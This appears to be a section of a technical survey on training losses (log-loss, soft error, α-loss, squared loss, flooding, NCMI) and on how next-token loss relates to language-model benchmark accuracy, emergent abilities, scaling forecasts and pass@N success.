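Soft error has become more important with language models, which often draw their answers at random. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that sees one demonstrated answer to each question, although many answers may be correct. They measure accuracy as the probability that a randomly drawn answer is correct.

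If the demonstrator belongs to a finite class Π of models and is always correct, minimising training log-loss on m demonstrations gives an accuracy within order (ln |Π|)/m of the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator's accuracy is Δ below the best possible, the bound has an extra term of order √(Δ ln |Π| / m). This is much like the same-loss bounds, which have a 1/n rate when there are no training mistakes. Unlike PACMAN's bound, this one guarantees an accuracy that approaches the demonstrator's as m grows. But it requires Π to contain the demonstrator's exact probabilities, which PACMAN's bound does not.

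Joshi and colleagues argue that this assumption is too strong, because the class would have to describe how particular people write their answers. They instead assume that the rule deciding which answers are correct belongs to a finite set. They show that minimising log-loss can then fail to learn, and they give another method that succeeds.

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, construct a small example of such a failure. Every question has three possible answers, and the first two are correct. The demonstrator u picks one of the two correct answers at random. The class contains u and many other models. On every question, each of the others gives one correct answer a probability of 5/8, the other correct answer 1/8 and the wrong answer 1/4.

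If no question appears twice in the training set, the class contains a model whose favourite answer matches the demonstrated one on every training question. Its training log-loss is −ln(5/8), or 0.47, while u's is 0.69. Minimising log-loss therefore selects a model that answers a quarter of all questions wrongly, even though the class contains u, which makes no mistakes. Dhanakshirur and colleagues show that for any sample size, some distribution of questions makes this happen with a probability bounded away from zero.

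The likelihood ratio shows what went wrong. On a new question, the selected model gives the demonstrator's random choice an average probability of 3/8, so −ln(1 − R) is 0.98 and the PACMAN gap is 0.51. The class has a separate model for every pattern of favourites, so the number of models that matter grows exponentially with the number of questions, and the complexity term (1/n) ln |H| never becomes small.

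A model can also have a low soft error and an infinite population log-loss. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coin that rarely lands heads. If none of the n training tosses is heads, the model with the lowest training log-loss assigns heads probability zero, so its population log-loss is infinite. If the true chance of heads is 1/n, about 37% of training sets contain no heads, and in those cases the model's soft error is only 1/n.

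Chen and colleagues therefore replace average log-loss with *coverage*, the chance that a response drawn from the data distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. Lower values are better. In the coin example, coverage is only 1/n, since heads is the only outcome whose probability the model badly underestimates. Chen and colleagues prove that for models trained on next-token log-loss, coverage can improve faster with more data than the population log-loss does, and without log-loss's dependence on response length.

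## Whether another training loss gives fewer errors

Soft error is the obvious candidate for a training loss that is closer to the error rate than log-loss is. It is differentiable, and it equals the error rate for a model that is always certain, but its gradient makes it difficult to train with.

If an example has two possible labels and the model gives the example's given label probability p, gradient descent raises the margin in proportion to 1 − p under log-loss and p(1 − p) under soft error. These values are almost equal when p is 0.99. When p is 0.01, the value is 0.99 under log-loss but only 0.0099 under soft error, so confident mistakes have almost no effect on training with soft error. That helps when the label is wrong or the example is an outlier, but it does harm when the model is wrong and needs correcting.

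### The outlier example again

In the earlier outlier example, 90% of the data had x = 1 and label +1, and 10% had x = 20 and label −1, so a positive weight w errs on 10% of the data and a negative one on 90%. The soft error is

R(w) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(w)) + 0.1 / (1 + exp(−20w))

As w grows, R(w) falls towards 0.1, its lowest possible value. So soft error, unlike log-loss, has the right target here.

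Gradient descent from w = 0 doesn't reach it. The slope there is −0.225 + 0.5 = 0.275, so w becomes negative and settles in a local minimum near −0.096, where the soft error is 0.484 and the error rate is 90%. At w = 0 every example has p = 1/2, so the extra factor p halves every example's contribution to the gradient, and the outliers still outweigh the rest, as they do under log-loss. Gradient descent would start in the same wrong direction on any loss that depends only on the margin and slopes downwards at zero.

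| Training loss | Starting weight | Final weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0 | −0.06 | 90% |
| Log-loss | 1 | −0.06 | 90% |
| Soft error | 0 | −0.096 | 90% |
| Soft error | 1 | Grows without limit | 10% |

At the starting point w = 1, the model gives the outliers' true label a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The outliers therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient of the soft error, and the other 90% of the data determine which way w moves. A low hump in the soft error, which peaks at 0.516 when w = 0.096, separates the two outcomes. Training on log-loss and then switching to soft error would not help, because log-loss training ends on the wrong side of the hump.

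### Losses between log-loss and soft error

Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification*, study a family of losses that runs from one to the other. For α above 1, the α-loss is

(α / (α − 1)) × (1 − p^(1 − 1/α))

The α-loss tends to log-loss as α falls to 1 and to soft error as α goes to infinity. The magnitude of its gradient with respect to the margin is p^(1 − 1/α) × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

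| Probability of the true label | Push under log-loss | Push under α-loss, α = 2 | Push under soft error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.09 |

Sypherd and colleagues prove that the α-loss is a consistent surrogate for every α, so with enough data and a rich enough model, all these losses lead to the same decisions, though not to the same probabilities. If η is the true probability of the first label, the best score is α ln(η / (1 − η)), which is α times the best score under log-loss. With η = 0.7 and α = 2, the ideal model assigns the first label a probability of 0.845, and dividing its scores by a temperature of 2 would restore 0.7. Under soft error the best score is infinite, so the true probability can't be recovered from the ideal model's scores.

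For any α above 1, the loss on one example can't exceed α / (α − 1), which limits the effect of an outlier. But the loss is no longer convex in the margin, so the training loss of a linear classifier can have bad local minima, as in the outlier example.

The experimental evidence in the 2019 paper is thin. Sypherd and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, tuning the learning rate separately for each loss. Test accuracy was 85.4% with log-loss and 87.3% with α = 2. Logistic regression normally gets about 99% on this pair of digits, so neither run seems to have come close to the best linear classifier, and the difference may only reflect how quickly training progressed with each loss.

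### When soft error works and when it stalls

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on worked answers, treating each token as a label, with losses of the form (1 − p^a) / a. For a between 0 and 1, this is the α-loss with a = 1 − 1/α, and a = 1 gives soft error.

The result depended on how well the model could already predict the training answers. The tasks included mathematics, medical questions and "figfont" puzzles, in which the model reads words drawn in large letters made of text characters.

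| Task and model | Mean probability of training tokens before fine-tuning | Score after log-loss | Score after soft error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | About 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | About 0.01 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | About 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

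On the puzzles, the typical token had a probability near 0.01, where the gradient of soft error is about a hundred times smaller than that of log-loss. Li and colleagues also measured the mean probability of the training tokens after fine-tuning, which is one minus the training soft error. On the puzzles, this probability was higher after training on log-loss, so training on log-loss reduced the training soft error more than training on soft error itself did. In a simplified setting, Li and colleagues prove that if a model starts by guessing uniformly, gradient descent on log-loss lowers the soft error faster from the start of training than gradient descent on soft error does.

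Most of the gain in mathematics seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens rather than from a better-matched loss. In a long worked solution, these tokens are often arbitrary choices of wording. When Li and colleagues kept log-loss but dropped every token with a probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2% and LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 10.3%, about the same as with soft error. They also trained a smaller mathematics model only on the 10% of tokens to which it gave the highest probability, and both log-loss and soft error then did better than log-loss on all tokens.

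### Squared loss

Squared loss has a longer history as a rival to cross-entropy, and it comes in two versions that behave very differently. One version applies it to softmax probabilities, and confident mistakes again produce almost no gradient. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) finds that, in a symmetrical noiseless problem with K classes, the rate of learning has an extra factor of (K / (K − 1)) × p(1 − p) compared with cross-entropy, where p is the probability given to the correct class. Training starts at p = 1/K, where this factor is 1/K, so with 1,000 classes learning begins a thousand times more slowly.

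The other version removes the softmax and compares the raw scores with fixed targets, 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest. The gradient then grows with the distance between score and target. With two labels coded as ±1, the loss is (1 − m)² for a margin m, so a correct answer with a margin of 3 gets the same loss as a wrong answer with a margin of −1. In the outlier example, squared loss is lowest at w = −0.027, which also misclassifies 90% of the data. This loss doesn't seem to resemble the error rate any more than log-loss does.

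Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared squared loss with cross-entropy on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, averaging over five random starts. Squared loss was at least as accurate on 22 of them, though several of these were ties. The table shows some of the error rates, including some from runs that trained with squared loss for only as many epochs as cross-entropy needed.

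| Task and model | Cross-entropy | Squared loss | Squared loss, same epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (detecting paraphrases), BERT | 17.9% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| enwik8 (predicting text), Transformer-XL | 22.5% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Librispeech (word errors), VGG+BLSTM | 10.6% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 23.0% | 25.4% | 25.4% |

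On Librispeech, more than half of the advantage disappeared when training time was equal. Tuning also favoured cross-entropy in some ways and squared loss in others. Hui and Belkin took almost all their settings from earlier work that had tuned them for cross-entropy. But they also raised the learning rate for squared loss, and for tasks with 42 or more classes they rescaled the loss. With 1,000 classes, the target for the true label was 30 instead of 1, and its squared error counted 15 times as much. Squared loss did clearly worse on only one vision model, EfficientNet, whose designers had chosen the architecture for its results with cross-entropy.

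On separable data, log-loss can always be reduced by making the scores larger, whereas squared loss has finite targets and is lowest when the scores match them. With labels ±1, the ideal score under squared loss is 2η − 1, where η is the true probability of the label +1. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, prove that for very wide two-layer networks, squared loss with a penalty on the weights recovers these probabilities as the data grow. If the two classes are a fixed distance apart, the chance of any misclassification falls exponentially with the number of examples, apart from a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) extends their rates beyond this very wide setting. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, squared loss and cross-entropy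 had comparable error rates, but networks trained with squared loss were clearly better calibrated and more robust.

### When the two losses give the same classifier

For linear models with enough features, training on log-loss and training on squared loss can give the same classifier. Gradient descent on log-loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator, which is the shortest weight vector w with every training margin at least 1. Gradient descent on squared loss, started from zero, converges to the shortest w with every training margin exactly 1. Examples whose margin is exactly 1 under the maximum-margin separator are called *support vectors*. If every training example is a support vector, the two solutions are the same.

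Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, prove that this happens in high dimensions. For n training examples with d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, it is enough that

d > 10 n ln n + n − 1

The two classifiers are then identical with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For 100 examples, the condition requires 4,705 features.

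The least-squares solution is a weighted sum of the training inputs. It is also the maximum-margin separator if every input's weight has the same sign as its label. In high dimensions the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so fitting each label depends mainly on that input's own weight, which therefore takes the label's sign. In simulations, all the signs matched with far fewer features than the theorem for unequal variances requires.

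Whether the shared solution is any good depends on the data and on the test measure. Muthukumar and colleagues give a small set of favoured directions, which contain the signal, more variance than the many irrelevant ones. Let Z be the true output, with variance 1, whose sign is the label. The model's output on a new input is S × Z plus independent noise of standard deviation C. They call S the *survival* of the signal and C the *contamination*. Then

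squared test loss = (1 − S)² + C²

error rate = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(S / C)

The squared loss is low only if S is near 1 and C is near 0, but a large ratio S / C is enough for a low error rate. For example, if S = 0.1 and C = 0.01, the error rate is 3.2%, while the squared loss is 0.81, not much better than the 1.0 from always predicting zero. Multiplying the output by ten cuts the squared loss to 0.01 without changing the error rate.

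Such shrinkage occurs naturally when irrelevant directions hold most of the variance. Suppose there are n^1.5 features, of which √n are favoured, and the favoured ones hold a share n^(−q) of the total variance. As n grows, the shortest interpolating solution behaves in one of these ways:

| Value of q | Squared test loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.75 | Tends to 1, as bad as predicting zero | Tends to 0 |
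| Between 0.75 and 1 | Tends to 1 | Tends to 50% |

The squared loss here is for a model fitted to the real-valued outputs Z, and the error rate is for a model fitted to their signs. Fitting the signs multiplies the surviving signal by a further √(2/π), about 0.8. Neither this nor flipping a constant fraction of the labels, less than half, changes the limits.

The proof that the two losses agree is simplest in the equal-variance case. That case falls in the last row, where both losses give the same classifier, which is no better than guessing. But with more features, every point can be a support vector while the error rate still tends to zero. The analysis refutes the general claim that log-loss must classify better because it is the "classification" loss. It covers linear models with Gaussian features, so it does not show that the losses coincide in deep networks.

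### Stopping the push once the loss is low

Another approach keeps log-loss but doesn't minimise it all the way to zero. Ishida and colleagues proposed *flooding* in 2020. It minimises |L_train − θ|, where L_train is the average training loss and θ is a level the engineer picks, so training follows the gradient downhill while the loss is above θ and uphill when it is below. A later variant, SoftAD, applies a smooth version to each example separately, multiplying the example's gradient by u / √(u² + 1), where u is that example's loss minus θ.

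Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, asks when such a change of criterion changes the goal of training. A criterion here is any way of summarising a model's losses in one number, such as their average. Another example is the *tilted* loss, (1/γ) ln(average of exp(γ × loss)), which gives the largest losses more weight when γ is positive.

With the 0-1 loss, most criteria depend only on the error rate. Each loss is either 0 or 1, so the error rate determines the whole distribution of losses. Any criterion that can only get worse as mistakes become more common is therefore lowest where the error rate is lowest. Holland proves this for a broad class of criteria that includes the tilted loss and the average over the worst cases.

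With a surrogate such as log-loss, collapse depends on the model class. If the class contains every function, Holland proves that minimising the tilted log-loss also minimises the error rate, as does minimising any of a family of similar criteria built from increasing functions. If the class is small, different classifiers can minimise different criteria. One of his examples has only two classifiers. With the numbers set so that the first errs on 1% of the data and the second on 99%, the average log-loss is 0.17 for the first and 2.11 for the second. But the largest single loss is 4.02 for the first and 2.13 for the second, so minimising the largest loss selects the second classifier.

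Flooding can avoid collapse even when the class contains every function. Holland proves that if error-free classification is possible, there is some θ at which no error-free classifier minimises the flooding criterion. For log-loss with two labels, his proof sets θ above ln 2, which is higher than the average loss of any error-free classifier. Engineers use much lower levels. At θ = 0.05, an error-free model can meet the target exactly, but so can a model with an error rate of up to 7.2%, the limit given by E ≤ L / ln 2.

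Holland then trained networks on four image sets, choosing each method's setting by validation accuracy. The average flooding levels chosen were between 0.01 and 0.05. For the tilted loss, the best setting in every run was γ = 0, which is ordinary training. All methods had nearly the same test accuracy, but flooding and SoftAD had far lower test log-loss. SoftAD also kept the weights small. One would expect methods that stop the scores growing after the network has fitted the training set to improve its probabilities but leave the number of errors about the same.

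### A new loss in 2026

*Normalized Conditional Mutual Information Surrogate Loss for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Ye, Chi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss, NCMI, that compares images with class centroids instead of using the probability of the true label. The network turns each image into a list of positive numbers that sum to one, and a class's centroid is the average of these lists over its training images. NCMI is the average KL divergence between images and their own class's centroid, divided by a measure of how far images lie from the centroids of other classes, so it is low when classes are tight and well separated. The trained network predicts the class with the nearest centroid. *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification* (Yang, Hamidi and colleagues, 2023) had used the same quantity as a constraint on cross-entropy training, whereas Ye and colleagues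 minimise it directly.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.24% | 78.42% |
| Focal loss | 78.11% | 79.75% |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 78.37% | 79.10% |
| Supervised contrastive loss, large batches | 78.70% | 79.33% |
| NCMI, nearest centroid | 79.01% | 79.97% |

The headline gain over cross-entropy is 2.77 percentage points with ResNet-50. Label smoothing alone, which lowers the target for the true label slightly below 1 and shares the rest among the other labels, gains 2.13 points. The gain over the best competing method is 0.31 points with ResNet-50 and 0.22 with ResNet-101. On CIFAR-100, NCMI with nearest centroids beat cross-entropy by 0.4 to 1.0 points and focal loss by 0.05 to 0.35. NCMI's best results on CIFAR-100 came from freezing the network and training a new final layer with cross-entropy.

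The abstract also reports an 8.6% improvement in macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over classes, "over the strongest baseline" on CAMELYON-17, a set of microscope slides. In the results, 8.6% is the relative gain for the weakest of the four baselines, from 0.522 to 0.567, while the strongest gains 3.0%, from 0.689 to 0.710.

Ye and colleagues motivate the loss by its close relation to accuracy. Across pretrained ResNets, the correlation between NCMI and ImageNet accuracy was stronger than −0.997. But that compares a few networks from one family, and it doesn't show that lowering NCMI makes a network accurate. Their ablation on CIFAR-100 suggests that the gain comes from optimisation instead. With ResNet-18, the full method reached 76.45%, against 75.44% for cross-entropy. Accuracy fell to 74.9% without a step that centres the features, and to 1.72% with an ordinary softmax in place of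 their normalised sigmoid, where guessing would get 1%.

Focal loss also gives a reason to doubt that such gains come from a closer match to the error rate. It multiplies log-loss by a power of 1 − p, so easy examples count for less and confident mistakes dominate even more than under log-loss. Soft error does the opposite, yet focal loss gained 1.87 points on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Losses that depart from log-loss in opposite directions can both beat it, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from how they change training under a particular recipe. Ye and colleagues trained every loss on ImageNet for 1,000 epochs with the same learning rate and weight penalty, and that recipe may have suited plain cross-entropy worst. A closer match probably matters more when a few wrong labels or outliers would otherwise dominate the gradient, provided training starts from a model good enough to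 distinguish them from other examples.

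## Language models trained on next-token loss and scored on answers

A language model is a classifier over tokens. At each position in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and pre-training lowers the average log-loss on the token that follows. Engineers then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right. This score is only indirectly related to the loss, because it depends on whole answers to particular questions rather than on single tokens of ordinary text.

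### From loss per token to a right answer

The average loss does not show which tokens improved. Suppose one in 10,000 validation tokens is part of the answer to a sum. Cutting the loss on those tokens from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the average by only 0.00004, even though the model gets much better at arithmetic.

A model generates an answer one token at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the correct earlier tokens, so the answer's log-loss is the sum of its tokens' log-losses. If each token in a five-token answer has a log-loss of ℓ, the answer has probability exp(−5ℓ).

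| Loss per token | Probability of each token | Expected wrong tokens out of five | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 78% |

For a five-token answer, cutting the loss per token from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the answer's probability from 8% to 61%. For a 20-token answer, the same cut raises it from 0.005% to 14%, so a model that seemed unable to do the task starts to succeed.

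These figures are for an answer sampled at random from the model's probabilities. Many evaluations instead use greedy decoding, which takes the top-ranked token at each step. A token with a loss below ln 2 (0.693) must rank first, so greedy decoding gets the answer right if every token in it has a loss below ln 2. In the table, greedy decoding would already succeed every time at a loss of 0.5.

Averaging over questions loses more information. If the correct answer to every question has a total loss of 2.5, an answer sampled from the model is right 8% of the time. If half the correct answers have a loss of 0.1 and the other half 4.9, the average loss is still 2.5, but a sampled answer is right 46% of the time.

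In a multiple-choice benchmark, the correct option must also have a higher probability than every other option. Suppose its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 while a wrong option's rises from 0.005 to 0.03. The log-loss on the correct option falls from 4.6 to 3.9, but the model's choice changes from right to wrong.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested how the choice of score affects the correlation between a model's performance and the amount of computation used to train it. They used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and calculated the correlation separately for each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the rank correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The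 share fell to 40% when they divided that answer's probability by the total for all the options. Scoring each question as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

The Brier score, a squared error on the options' probabilities, did not solve the problem, because it too depends on the wrong options. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel the fluctuations in the wrong options' probabilities either. Moving probability between wrong options changes the mark only if one of them was close in probability to the correct option, so the average probability of the wrong options doesn't determine the accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, but that for a given probability of the correct option, those of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

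The size of the test also distorts the score. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

### The dispute over abrupt gains

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and said that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that these abilities seemed to appear abruptly mostly because of how answers were scored. They used the calculation above, in which the chance of getting every token right can rise sharply even if the loss per token falls smoothly with model size.

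"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model sizes, but when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as expected if each token has the same independent chance of being right.

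"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two of its 39 metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Switching from multiple-choice grade to the Brier score removed the sudden jumps in performance that the paper examined in Google's LaMDA models.

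Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. The Brier score, accuracy and the probability of the correct option all began to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below a threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks where changing the metric does not seem to remove the jump, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table.

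In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for sudden jumps in performance. They trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points, with sums of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether they had learned to handle longer sums. The chance of landing in the successful cluster rose gradually with model size. Someone who trains only one model at each size therefore sees a sudden jump at the first size where the run succeeds.

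The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the all-or-nothing score did not cause them. They found the same pattern across 80 runs in which they reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and retrained it on news text with 10% exam questions. Some runs scored near zero on MMLU and the others at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The log-loss on the answers also formed two clusters. This experiment is less striking than the one with addition, because the clusters differed mainly in whether the model had learned to reply in the multiple-choice format.

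*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp gains at random times during training in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, trained from ten different starting points per size. The gains occurred when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task.

A jump in accuracy is weak evidence of a jump in the underlying probabilities, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued. But their formula assumes that the loss on the task's tokens falls smoothly, and for some tasks it doesn't. The average pre-training loss can still fall smoothly in those cases, because it combines a huge number of these abrupt drops.

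### How well pre-training loss predicts accuracy

Training a large model is expensive, so engineers try to forecast its accuracy from smaller models. Many first predict the pre-training loss from the amount of computation, then the accuracy from the loss.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Accuracy improved predictably on only 18 of them, meaning that it closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the rest, accuracy jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell.

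The choice of validation text also affected which training corpus looked better. On CoQA, a question-answering task, models trained on the web corpus RedPajama seemed to do better at a given loss than models trained on another web corpus, C4, when the loss was measured on C4. The order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code. They also compared ten tasks across two studies and showed three where the trends differed. For one of these, BoolQ, the trend was missing from one study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Their analysis reuses other people's models, and they acknowledge that better methods may make the forecasts more reliable.

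Prediction can work well under controlled conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They skipped the loss and fitted accuracy Q directly to training computation C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing scores zero. The formula has the same form as the one in the five-token example, where −ln Q is five times the loss per token. If that loss falls as a power of C, so does −ln Q. They fitted A and α separately for each benchmark on the smaller runs, then predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

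Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting accuracy through the loss adds the errors of two fits. Avoiding this may partly explain their success, but they also kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and left out runs less than five points above chance, where abrupt gains begin. Their formula can extend a trend that has already started, but it can't predict when accuracy will rise sharply on a task where every small model still scores at chance.

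The training data seem to be the most important thing to hold constant. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the pre-training data determine how the loss on one data set relates to the loss on another. Model size, tokenizer and even large differences in architecture had little effect. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, accordingly assume that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal abilities, and use this to compare architectures with little compute.

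*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar success with several ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Mean accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve as a function of validation loss, across all the methods and model sizes. For mathematics, trivia and programming, the small models' accuracy was close to chance, so the study used log-loss on the reference answer instead. The single curve for those tasks therefore relates one loss to another and doesn't show that validation loss predicts correct answers.

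Loss on generic text predicts accuracy poorly when models differ in their data and later training. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. Log-loss on web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with accuracy. They also ran worked solutions from stronger models through each of the 18 and recorded 80 statistics of its token probabilities. A weighted combination of these statistics reached a rank correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks not used to fit the weights.

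That comparison favours the combination, because Patel and colleagues fitted its weights to accuracy on the other benchmarks but did not fit the loss in this way. A single statistic chosen in the same way reached 0.54. They most often selected the share of tokens on which the model's top guess matched the solution, with rare tokens counting for more. A log-loss measured on worked solutions, with extra weight on tokens to which the stronger model gave high probability, did no better than the loss on web text (0.33), so choosing more relevant text was not enough on its own.

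*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also does not assume that the average loss is enough to predict accuracy. It trains a network to forecast accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the language model's past scores.

A model can generalise perfectly even if nobody could have predicted its accuracy from its loss. For example, it might score 60% both on a benchmark and on fresh questions of the same kind. Schaeffer and colleagues compared log-probability with accuracy on the same test questions, so the difference between them contains no generalisation gap. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, by contrast, one-layer models were always right on sums of the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer ones. This is a failure to generalise, and a smoother metric would not remove it.

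### Success within N attempts

If a program can check answers, as with computer code or formal proofs, a model can try a question repeatedly. Let p be the chance that one randomly drawn answer is correct. All of N independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success, often called pass@N, is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For a single question, raising p, the chance that one attempt is correct, raises the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct, whatever N is. Over several questions, the best model can depend on N. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two questions. One model always gets the first right and the second wrong, so it scores 50% however many attempts it makes. Another has a 10% chance of getting each question right on each attempt, so it scores 10% with one attempt,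 52% with seven and over 99% with 50.

They found the same conflict in practice when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems to give the final answer without any working. They tested the model on 500 other problems after each pass through the training set.

| Passes through the data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
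| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training on log-loss improved the model's first attempt but lowered its chance of success within 256 attempts by 21 percentage points. The model had become increasingly confident in its most frequent answers, which were mostly wrong, so further attempts tended to repeat the same mistake. Easy problems contributed to this, and near the end of the first pass, training on the easiest ones was already worsening the results for 256 attempts.

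Chen, Raventós and colleagues treat minimising log-loss as equivalent to maximising success on the first attempt, which is true for one question but not for an average over several. In their two-question example, the model that does better with many attempts has an average log-loss of 2.30, while the other model's is infinite because it gives one correct answer probability zero. The fall in the table therefore looks like overfitting to the training log-loss. On the test problems, the log-loss may well have risen as confident mistakes accumulated, as it does in image classifiers.

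Their remedy is to train on −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N), where p is now the probability of the reference answer. By the chain rule, the derivative of this loss with respect to p is

−N(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

The derivative of ordinary log-loss, −ln p, is −1/p. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the new loss scales each example's gradient:

F = Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

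| Probability of the answer, p | Success within 256 attempts | Gradient relative to log-loss, F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.5% | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 23% | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 0.00000000005 |

Training therefore almost stops on an answer once its probability is well above 1/N, and does little to make the model certain of it. Maximising the success rate instead of its logarithm would multiply F by that rate, so questions with a success rate near zero would have little effect too.

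The gains were clear but modest when the model also learned to write out its working. After five passes, the success rate within 64 attempts was 64.3% with the new loss (N = 64) and 60.9% with log-loss, but the success rate on the first attempt was lower with the new loss, at 7.8% compared with 9.9%. Longer training with log-loss also did less harm here, lowering success within 64 attempts by only 0.8 points between the third and fifth passes, which is close to the measurement error.

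### What coverage adds

Repeated sampling can only find an answer if the model gives it some probability. *The Coverage Principle* defines *coverage* as the share of responses in the data that the model makes at least N times less likely than they are in the data. It proves that low coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when drawing about N responses and keeping the best, provided that the data contain good responses often enough.

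Log-loss does limit coverage, but weakly. If KL is the model's excess log-loss summed over a whole response, then

coverage ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

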